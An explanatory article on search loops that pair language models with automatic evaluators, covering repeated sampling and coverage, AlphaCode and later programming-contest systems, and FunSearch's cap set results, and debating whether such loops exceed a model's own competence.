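# Search loops that pair a language model with an automatic evaluator, and how far they exceed the model alone

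## What a search loop is and why a model's competence might limit it

A search loop is software that repeatedly calls a language model, scores each output automatically and uses the scores to decide what to keep or try next. Language models are neural networks that produce text, including computer programs and mathematical proofs, and any one output may be wrong. A search loop can tolerate wrong outputs because it discards them. DeepMind's AlphaCode used this method to solve programming-contest problems in 2022, and AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found new mathematical constructions and faster engineering code. Both systems produced results that their models did not produce in single attempts. How far such a system can exceed the model alone is disputed.

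The model in a search loop is the generator, which proposes candidates such as programs, proofs or actions. The evaluator scores or accepts candidates without human involvement. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a simulator or another model.

Suppose the task is to fit ten equal circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, and make them as large as possible. A candidate is a list of the ten centres, or twenty numbers. A short program can compute the largest radius these centres allow, which is either half the distance between the two closest centres or the shortest distance from any centre to a wall, whichever is smaller. This radius is the score, and computing it takes 45 distances between pairs of centres and 40 distances to walls.

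A first candidate might use ten places in a four-by-four grid, which allows a radius of 0.125. The loop sends this candidate and its score to the model with a request for a better one. If the reply allows a radius of 0.13, the loop stores it and uses it in the next request. The loop would drop a reply that allows only 0.11. The best packing of ten circles has a radius of about 0.148, so many rounds of improvement are possible.

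Finding a good packing is much harder than checking one. If each of the twenty numbers could take only 100 values, there would be 10^40 arrangements, nearly all of them bad, yet scoring any one of them would still take only 85 distance calculations. Many problems are like this. NP is a large class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, and nobody has proved whether all of these problems can also be solved quickly. The packing program can check that a packing is valid and measure how good it is, but it can't confirm that no better one exists.

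Engineers ran loops of this kind, called evolutionary algorithms, long before language models existed. They hand-wrote the step that varies a candidate, which flipped random bits or spliced two parents together. A 2026 University of Virginia lecture on coding agents describes the newer systems as the same cycle of variation, evaluation and selection, with a language model replacing the hand-written step. A loop performs evolutionary search when it feeds its best earlier candidates back to the generator.

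### The argument that agency is cheap and competence is not

A search loop is a kind of scaffold, which is any software around a model that gives it memory, tools, repeated calls or a goal. According to *What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody knows the limits of scaffolding. Much of the doubt about those limits comes from experience with agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps.

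A language model on its own answers a prompt and stops. In 2023, programmers began to wrap models in scripts such as AutoGPT, which used very little code to keep the model working toward a goal. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a post from that year, describes how these scripts work. A user enters a goal, and a scripted prompt has the model split it into subgoals. Each subgoal leads to an action, such as a web search. The script then calls the model again to judge whether the subgoal is complete, and either retries or moves on. For memory, the script searches text files from earlier steps and pastes the closest matches into the next prompt. In a thought experiment in *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, a text model with no goals of its own answers a request by writing a small program that calls the model again, which suggests that even less may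 be needed to produce an agent.

If goals, memory and persistence are so easy to add, they probably do not explain the difference between weak and strong systems. The competence bound is the claim that a system built around a model can do no better than the model's own competence allows. The scaffold around the model contains no knowledge of the task. The same model produces every plan, action and verdict on the last action, so a model that cannot tell a promising research idea from a dead end gains little from forty more chances to choose. Long chains may even make matters worse. If each step fails 5% of the time, a fifteen-step task succeeds only 46% of the time. Careful defenders of the bound concede that an enormous scaffold could in principle find anything by chance, but they claim that work far above the model's level would require an absurd amount of scaffolding.

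Early results supported the view that a model's competence limits what a loop can achieve. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay of June 2024, called the results of AutoGPT and similar wrappers underwhelming after a year of work by many start-ups, and blamed the models' difficulty with planning and with novel problems. A note added in October 2024 reported that o1-preview, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length, did far better on the planning puzzles that had defeated earlier models, so the improvement came from a better model rather than from a wrapper.

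The same essay describes a case that counts against the bound. Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o and a Python interpreter to get very good results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that were hard for models of the time. He had the model write many programs for each puzzle and ran them on the puzzle's worked examples. AutoGPT relied on the model to judge its own progress, but Greenblatt's programs were tested outside the model. The argument for the bound depends on the premise that the model makes every judgement in the system, which is false when the system includes an automatic evaluator.

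Other writers reject the bound on broader grounds. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* speculates that the parts added to a model reinforce one another, as they do in human thought. A system that can pick out the hard part of a task also recalls more useful memories, and better memories improve its next plan. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more generally that an agent can match any system that only answers, because it can always choose just to answer, and that it can do better wherever acting helps. For example, if a robot arm must learn to grip, a collection of random movements would contain almost no successful grips, because a grip needs a long run of fine adjustments. An agent can test its best sequence so far, learn from the outcome and test a better one. However, most of Gwern's cases concern systems that keep training, and a search loop usually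 leaves its model unchanged, so only the practice of testing the best candidate and building on it carries over.

Measurements show that scaffolds improve performance, but they don't settle why. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how many times more training compute an unassisted model would need to match each published improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. On one mathematics benchmark, using a verifier to rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best was equivalent to using over 26 times the training compute, but took about 200 times as much compute to produce each answer. They drew these figures from other people's experiments and had low confidence in any single one.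 They also found that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, so the techniques seem to multiply a model's competence more than replace it.

A stronger model might need less help from a scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports findings consistent with this: better models increasingly seem to build useful procedures for themselves, which would shrink the advantage of scaffolds that developers supply. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) expected the same pattern but did not find it. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points, the largest gap in the study; for GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14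 points if they count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a model's score clearly depends on its scaffold as well as on the model itself.

### Repeated attempts and coverage

To say how much a loop adds, one needs a baseline. Unaided competence is what a model achieves in one attempt, however long its reasoning, with no outside feedback. On a task with right and wrong answers it comes down to a probability p that the attempt is correct. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

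coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.001 of solving a task on each attempt, a person who tries it once has a 99.9% chance of seeing it fail and would then reasonably conclude that it cannot do the task. Coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is about 63% with 1,000 attempts and 99.995% with 10,000. If p = 0, coverage is zero for every k.

p is almost never exactly zero. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every sequence of text some probability will eventually produce any answer. Choosing tokens (the word-pieces that models write in) at random would too, but with a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of producing a given correct 200-token program in one attempt is 10^-1000. The bound therefore makes sense only relative to a budget of attempts, and in practice it matters whether p is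 one in a thousand or one in a number with hundreds of digits.

Both situations occurred in their experiments. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the day, built on stronger models, solved 43%. But every model in the Pythia family, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the contest problems with 10,000 attempts at each. For any one problem, that result puts p below roughly 0.0003, with 95% confidence. It doesn't show whether a model would need a million attempts or more than anyone could ever run.

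*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the success rate from a sample of attempts into the formula consistently underestimates coverage. If the true p is 0.001, a sample of 1,000 attempts contains no successes 37% of the time, and the formula then gives zero for every k. The paper's remedy is to generate n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one of the correct ones.

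The average success rate over many problems also climbs more slowly than the formula suggests for a single problem. If half the problems in a test have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.0001, a hundred attempts solve nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second, for an average near 50%. Ten thousand attempts raise it only to about 82%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this pattern on mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with k, but the average improves much more slowly, as a power law, because a tail of problems has tiny p.

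High coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, is useful only if the correct attempt can be identified. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct mathematical word problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of majority votes and learned scoring models, which had to choose one answer without a reliable check, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. An automatic evaluator that gives correct verdicts closes that gap. A system with such an evaluator can do better than its model does in one attempt, contrary to the simplest form of the competence bound.

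### Keeping partial improvements

Repeated sampling needs the model to produce the whole answer in a single attempt, whereas evolutionary search can build it up over many. Suppose a good solution combines ten separate improvements, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of proposing each. The chance of getting all ten in one attempt is (1/100)^10, or 10^-20. A computer that tested a million complete candidates per second would need about three million years on average to find one. If the loop instead keeps each improvement when it appears and then searches for the next, each takes about 100 proposals, so all ten take about 1,000. If the improvements can come in any order, about 300 proposals are enough.

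Real loops can work in this piecemeal way. The University of Virginia lecture describes AVO, a 2026 system from the chip maker NVIDIA that ran for seven days to improve code for attention, a central operation in language models. It explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. Three of the changes, each using a different technique, raised speed by 8.1%, 2.1% and 1.1%. The final code ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which took experts months to engineer. AVO's generator was itself an agent that could run tests and read the results before submitting a candidate, so each step involved far more work than one reply from a model.

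The saving depends on each improvement raising the score by itself. If two of the ten help only in combination, a proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both, and the expected total rises from 1,000 proposals to 10,800. If all ten help only in combination, the expected total returns to 10^20. The packing score has this problem. When two separate pairs of circles are equally tight, moving one pair apart leaves the radius unchanged, so the loop has no basis for keeping the move. A designer could fix this with partial credit, which scores better failures above worse ones, for example by also counting the tight pairs. For many problems, nobody knows what the right partial credit would be.

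The model must also be able to produce each improvement. The 1 in 100 chance of success depends on the model as well as the problem. If the seventh improvement needs an idea that the model won't produce in any practical number of attempts, the loop stalls at six, however good the evaluator is. Easy improvements also tend to come first. If the chance of success halved after each improvement, the ten improvements would take about 102,000 proposals. On the other hand, the model may make better proposals when it has a strong candidate to build on, in which case the chance would rise as the search went on. This arithmetic can't determine which effect is larger. It also assumes that the evaluator is always correct, but a long search is likely to find candidates that the evaluator misjudges.

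A model in such a loop has to be good enough to produce the next step rather than the whole answer, but someone has to write a score that reflects that step. Automatic checking may remove the limit set by the model's competence, or it may move that limit from the answer to the step and from the model to the people who design the evaluator.

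## AlphaCode: a million programs filtered by example tests

AlphaCode's model writes many complete programs for a problem, and software picks a few to submit. The model writes each program independently, rather than building on earlier candidates as evolutionary search does. Programming contests suit this method because a computer marks every entry. The problem statement usually gives one or two example inputs with their correct outputs. The contest's server runs each submitted program on a larger set of hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. Wrong submissions carry a penalty, so a system that writes a million programs has to choose among them before submitting any.

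### From a million samples to ten submissions

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained models of up to 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on public code from GitHub, then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions labelled correct or incorrect. For each new problem, the system generated up to a million programs. To vary the programs, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and included a random difficulty rating and random topic tags in each prompt. Every prompt also included the label for a correct solution, because the model had trained on both kinds.

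The system ran each program on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the samples; for the 41-billion-parameter model, an average of 0.73% passed, or roughly 7,300 in a million. On about one problem in ten, no program passed. The researchers allowed themselves only ten submissions per problem, to imitate the penalties that human contestants face, so on most problems they still had far more candidates than they could submit.

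Many of the surviving programs were the same algorithm written differently. To group them, the system used a second model to write new test inputs for the problem. It ran the survivors on these inputs and clustered programs that gave identical outputs, which didn't require knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways, so programs in a larger cluster were more likely to be correct.

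With ten submissions allowed per problem, the largest model solved 21.0% of a set of unseen problems when it generated 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Clustering contributed 2.4 percentage points of the 34.2%. Filtering mattered much more. Without it, extra samples barely helped, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a hundred. Even with filtering and clustering, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than it would have if it could submit every sample.

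Li and colleagues also ran the system on ten contests from December 2021 on Codeforces, a website that hosts regular programming competitions. Each contest had more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, close to the median contestant, and needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, its average rank improved only to the top 48.8%, and it needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

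Training on GitHub code helped a smaller version of the model more than a hundredfold increase in samples did. Without that stage, the model solved 10.5% of problems from 100,000 samples, whereas with it the model solved 12.4% from 1,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes an even larger difference. AlphaCode 2 kept the procedure but used Gemini Pro, a much stronger model, and added a second Gemini model to score programs and pick the most promising one in each of the ten largest clusters. It solved 43% of 77 recent contest problems, against 25% for the original, and would have beaten an estimated 85% of contestants. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode had achieved with a million. Part of that ten-thousandfold reduction came from better training data and the new scoring model rather than the stronger generator. More sampling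 still improved results, and AlphaCode 2 itself used up to a million samples per problem.

### How coverage grows, and what happens without a check

AlphaCode's solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further gain cost several times as much as the last. Brown and colleagues found similar curves on other tasks and fitted them with the formula

log c ≈ a·k^b,

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and the task. A curve through their two results on the software faults of SWE-bench Lite, 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21, and would reach about 70% at 2,500 attempts if the pattern held that far. Within a family of models, the curves had nearly the same shape but started at different places. A weaker model therefore needed its budget multiplied by a roughly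 constant factor to keep up with a stronger one.

Several attempts with a cheap model can solve more problems for less money than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But these figures count a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests, and programmers often have no such tests for a newly reported bug.

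On mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues had to select answers by majority vote or with learned scoring models, and selection stopped improving after about 100 samples. Majority voting was bound to stall because it chooses the most common answer, so a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts never wins. A learned scoring model could in principle have found such answers, but it failed to identify good reasoning often enough. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to school-level problems and judged over 90% of them sound, including most of those on problems that the language model usually got wrong.

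### Does sampling exceed the model or reveal it?

Sampling arguably only reveals what the model could already do, since even a program that appears once in 100,000 samples came from the model. Choosing one of a million samples can raise the chance of producing any particular program by a factor of a million at most. AlphaCode's vocabulary had 8,000 tokens, so a random guess at two tokens would be right once in 64 million tries. Selection therefore supplied less than two tokens' worth of information, and the model supplied the rest, for programs that could run to hundreds of tokens.

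On the other hand, people don't usually say that someone can do something if they succeed once in 100,000 tries and can't tell which try succeeded. AlphaCode's correct programs were useless until the tests separated them from the rest. Repeated sampling can go well beyond the model's unaided competence but never beyond its coverage, so the dispute is over which of the two to call the model's ability.

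In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which companies use to train reasoning models. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the kinds of output that received good marks more likely. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training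 raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

On a set of hard contest mathematics problems, the original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions easier to reach but adds no new ones and loses some rare ones. If so, reinforcement learning does in advance what a search loop does when the model is used, which is to concentrate on the good part of what the model already produces by checking it automatically.

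With many attempts, a model can reach the right number by guessing or bad reasoning, which may inflate some coverage figures. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on competition-style mathematics problems when it had 10,000 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 harder contest problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Their boundary, like the competence bound, is defined only for a given number of attempts, and they kept to realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024.

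Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, can move the boundary. Yue and colleagues found that it raised coverage at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) later argued that reinforcement learning can also move the boundary if the training follows a curriculum, usually a planned order of problems, often from easier to harder.

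The order could plausibly matter because, as Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, in a common form of this training the model learns from a problem only when some attempts succeed and others fail. They used 16 attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, at least one succeeds only 1.6% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing from the problem. If practice on easier problems first raised that chance to 0.05, the figure would be 56%. Training in stages could then lead the model to solutions that would take too many samples to find with the original model. Ficek and colleagues' results look more like those of Yue and colleagues, though. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning raised their small model's single-attempt score on a set of olympiad problems from 21.7%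 to 24.9%, while training on a stronger model's solutions raised it to 46.7%. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result.

### Hand-built selection against o3

Two OpenAI systems show how training can replace some of the work done by a search. The first, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, divides each problem into separately scored subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a pipeline much like AlphaCode's. The system drew 10,000 samples for each subtask, had the model write random test inputs and programs to validate them, and clustered the samples by their outputs. It then ranked the clusters using a learned score and the results of the available tests,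 with weights that engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads.

This system scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile of contestants. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the pipeline added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold, which shows that the model had written programs good enough for gold but the pipeline hadn't selected them.

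The simplest check, discarding programs that failed the public tests, also produced most of the gain on Codeforces, where players have ratings like those in chess. It raised the o1-ioi model's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the rest of the pipeline raised it to 2214.

OpenAI's next model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and reached a rating of 2724 with no such pipeline. On the 2024 IOI problems, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. With this crude selection rule, o3 scored 395.64 points. One reason the rule was enough is that o3 had learned to test its own work. On hard problems, it often writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to trust, runs both programs on small inputs and looks for disagreements. The slow program supplies the correct outputs that AlphaCode's generated inputs lacked.

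OpenAI's o3 scored higher with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so one model's coverage did not limit the next model's score. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI tested o3 after the contest and trained this version on newer data, although that data predated the 2024 problems.

An attempt by o3 isn't strictly unaided, because the model runs code and reads the results while it works. The model now chooses what to test, but an ordinary computer still runs the programs, and the results can contradict what the model expected its code to do.

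### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Later results continued this trend. At IOI 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, an OpenAI system placed sixth against 330 human contestants, using only a lightweight scaffold to select answers. A month later, another OpenAI system entered the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams in which a problem counts only if a program passes every hidden test. It solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Its first submission was correct on 11 problems. The hardest problem took nine submissions, so for that problem, at least, the judge's rejections still helped select the program.

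The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan, has one division for exact algorithms and another for open-ended optimisation, where programs compete for the highest score. In 2025 a human, Przemysław Dębiak, won the optimisation division with about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model (heise, *AI loses in coding duel*). In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the organisers chose an optimisation problem they expected to favour humans, and that Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

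In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's Borys Minaiev describes the system as a model with a small harness to increase the computation it used during the contest. Several attempts at two of the problems failed in the first two hours, and the system solved one of them after about three hours. Continuing to try still helped a model this strong, even with little scaffolding.

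By October 2026, two models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, for less than $7 per test. GPT-6 Astra used about 960,000 tokens per test, enough for a lot of trial and error within a single run.

Weaker models still gain a lot from search outside the model. Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA ran their system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports. The run was unofficial, the IOI did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GPUs.

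GenCorrect works in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, and software submitted the ten that differed most from one another. The judge returned a score for every subtask. The next prompt contained the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already worked and improve what did not. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system ranked them on tests that the model had also written.

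The team accepted a worse model to get more candidates. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision cut its single-attempt score on the IOI 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let it write 3.7 times as fast. After the contest, they repeated the run five times with 200 programs in every round. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72, so the larger last round used in the contest may have made little difference.

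On the IOI 2025 problems, an earlier version of the same model scored 304 with one attempt per problem, 343.9 after GenCorrect's first round and 502.0 after the fifth. GenCorrect generated up to 1,000 programs per problem to reach 502.0. The model would have scored 505 if it could have submitted 200 independent samples per problem, with no feedback or selection. For this model, feedback mostly reduced the number of submissions needed for a similar score from 200 per problem to 50, and did not clearly raise the score beyond what repeated sampling could reach.

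On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a program either passes or fails, the larger model went from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suspect that these verdicts gave the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores, which show how much of a problem a failed program solved.

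## FunSearch: evolving short programs for the cap set problem

FunSearch, a search loop that Google DeepMind published in December 2023, gave its model earlier programs to improve, as GenCorrect did. It applied evolutionary search to problems whose best answers nobody knew, and found a larger solution to the cap set problem than mathematicians had.

### Easy to check, hard to find

In two dimensions, the cap set problem is to choose as many points as possible from a three-by-three grid, with coordinates 0, 1 and 2, so that no three lie on a line. Lines wrap around the edges of the grid, so three different points lie on a line whenever each coordinate adds up to a multiple of 3. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) lie on a line because both coordinates add up to 3. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain no line, and any fifth point would complete one. The largest cap set in two dimensions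 has four points.

The same rule applies in n dimensions, where the grid has 3^n points. In three, four, five and six dimensions, the largest known cap sets have 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

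Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can check a proposed set by computing the third point for each pair and looking for it in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. But Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate in *X-evolve* that there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points.

### One function inside a fixed skeleton

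FunSearch has its model write a short function rather than a list of points. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, wrote the rest of the Python program, called the skeleton. The model's function takes a point and returns a number, its priority. The skeleton computes the priority of all 6,561 points and adds the highest-priority point to the set. It then rules out every point that would complete a line with two chosen points, and repeats these steps until no points remain. The score is the size of the finished set.

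Any function that runs within 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory therefore produces a valid cap set, and its score is the size of that set. The search starts from a function that gives every point a priority of 0. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, which selects exactly the points with no 2 among their coordinates, so the first score is 2^8, or 256.

Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the header of a new version for the model to complete. The model writes four completions, and the loop runs each one and stores those that work. To choose the earlier versions, the loop groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a parameter that starts at 0.1. At that value, one extra point of score makes a group about 22,000 times as likely to be picked.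 Within a group, the loop favours shorter programs.

Such a strong preference could soon let variants of one early success crowd out all other programs. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, called islands. Each prompt uses programs from a single island, and the new programs go back to that island. Every four hours, the loop deletes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that FunSearch evolves only Python code, whereas its successor AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language.

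### A larger cap set and a better bound

Four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. At that success rate, there is about an even chance that none of 24 runs would find one that large.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, n. Its size grows roughly as C^n, but nobody knows the constant C. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of the two, so repeatedly pairing an s-point cap set in n dimensions with itself proves that C is at least s^(1/n). The four-point set in two dimensions gives C ≥ 2. With this method, the new 512-point set in eight dimensions gives a bound of 2.181, below the 2.196 from the old 112-point set in six dimensions.

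The better bounds came from admissible sets, lists of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into much larger ones. *New lower bounds for cap sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had used them to raise the bound from 2.2173 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly 20 years. FunSearch raised it to 2.2202 with an admissible set of 237,984 vectors. All 15 of its reported runs on admissible sets beat Tyrrell's bound, so this was a much easier task for the loop than finding a 512-point cap set directly.

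The true constant could still be much higher, since the best upper bound is about 2.755, as Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) report in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*. In November 2026, Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* raised the lower bound from 2.22175 to 2.2292, an increase more than three times as large as FunSearch's. Lu's construction uses, among other ingredients, a seven-dimensional projection of FunSearch's 512-point set.

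Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin without knowing what comes next. The evolved function gives each bin a priority. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the bin that would have the least room left over. In ten runs on one kind of data, FunSearch's functions used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit. All ten runs beat best fit on test cases with twice as many items as those used in the search.

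The evolved rules usually choose the tightest bin only when the item almost fills it, and otherwise choose one that leaves a larger gap. In one data set, no item was smaller than 20, so when best fit left a gap of 18 or 19, no later item could fill it.

### Which parts mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch's parts by removing or simplifying them and then searching for an admissible set of 3,003 vectors, the largest possible of its type. They gave each version five runs of up to about 2.5 million programs. The full system reached that size in two runs, and a version with only one earlier program in each prompt reached it in one. Versions without separate islands, without evolution or without the skeleton never reached it. Five runs are too few to rank versions with similar results, but removing evolution or the skeleton also made the average best set much smaller.

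The version without evolution sampled repeatedly from the original prompt, as AlphaCode does. It failed, which suggests that plain sampling would have needed far more attempts to find the solutions that FunSearch reached by feeding programs back to the model.

The researchers also replaced the model with random edits, such as inserting an arithmetic operation or changing a constant. They tuned these edits with FunSearch's best programs in mind, and the search generated more than 50 million programs. Every run stalled at least 240 vectors short of the complete set. They were still surprised by how well the random edits did, and took this as a sign of how much the skeleton and the selection process contribute.

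Traditional solvers handled only smaller cases. Tyrrell had searched for admissible sets with a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. For each case, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of a modern solver in parallel for at least 50 hours. Without hints, the solver found a complete set in nine dimensions but failed in ten, while FunSearch succeeded in up to twelve. With Tyrrell's handcrafted constraints, the solver reached eleven dimensions. FunSearch reached fifteen, but only after the researchers restricted it to sets with a symmetry that its earlier programs had revealed. They did not report testing the solver with the same restriction, so the comparison without hints is fairer.

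### Why search for programs

Listing 512 points in eight dimensions takes 4,096 digits, and a single wrong digit can put three points on a line. A short priority function determines all 512 points. A small edit to the function can change the whole set, for instance by favouring every point whose second and last coordinates match, whereas changing one digit in a list affects only one point.

The number of possible programs is enormous too. AlphaCode's vocabulary of 8,000 tokens allows about 10^390 sequences of 100 tokens. Searching among programs helps because a language model rarely writes meaningless ones, and because short programs tend to produce regular objects. Omar Fawzi, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, argued in the talk *FunSearch* (2026) that the method suits cap sets because the problem is highly structured, so it is reasonable to hope for a structured solution. If the largest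 cap set in some dimension had no pattern, no short program would describe it and FunSearch would probably miss it.

The results showed the preference for regular objects. Three of five runs found a complete admissible set in twelve dimensions, and all three sets had the same kind of symmetry, although fewer than 1% of such sets have it. The researchers noticed the symmetry by reading one of the programs, which treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within a group left the priority unchanged. To make the pattern clearer, they evolved the program further with a score that slightly penalised high priorities for vectors that the skeleton then had to reject.

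The researchers then rewrote the skeleton to consider only symmetric sets. In 24 dimensions, this reduced the number of vectors to rank from 282 billion to fewer than 6 million, and searching this smaller space produced the record bound of 2.2202. In *FunSearch*, Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) quote Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, as saying of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

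### What the people and the model contributed

People had therefore done much of the work before the loop began, and some of it between runs. They chose a problem with a fast, exact score that rises in small steps. They wrote the skeleton and knew from decades of earlier mathematics that a better admissible set would improve the bound. In a later version of FunSearch for programming contests, a programmer likewise wrote the backbone of a solution, and the model evolved the function that guides it.

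The model only needed to write plausible variations on a short function. Most runs used Codey, a code-writing model from Google. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, less than half the size of AlphaCode's largest model, did slightly worse in the same loop. It never found the complete set of 3,003 vectors, but it found sets large enough to beat the previous bound on C.

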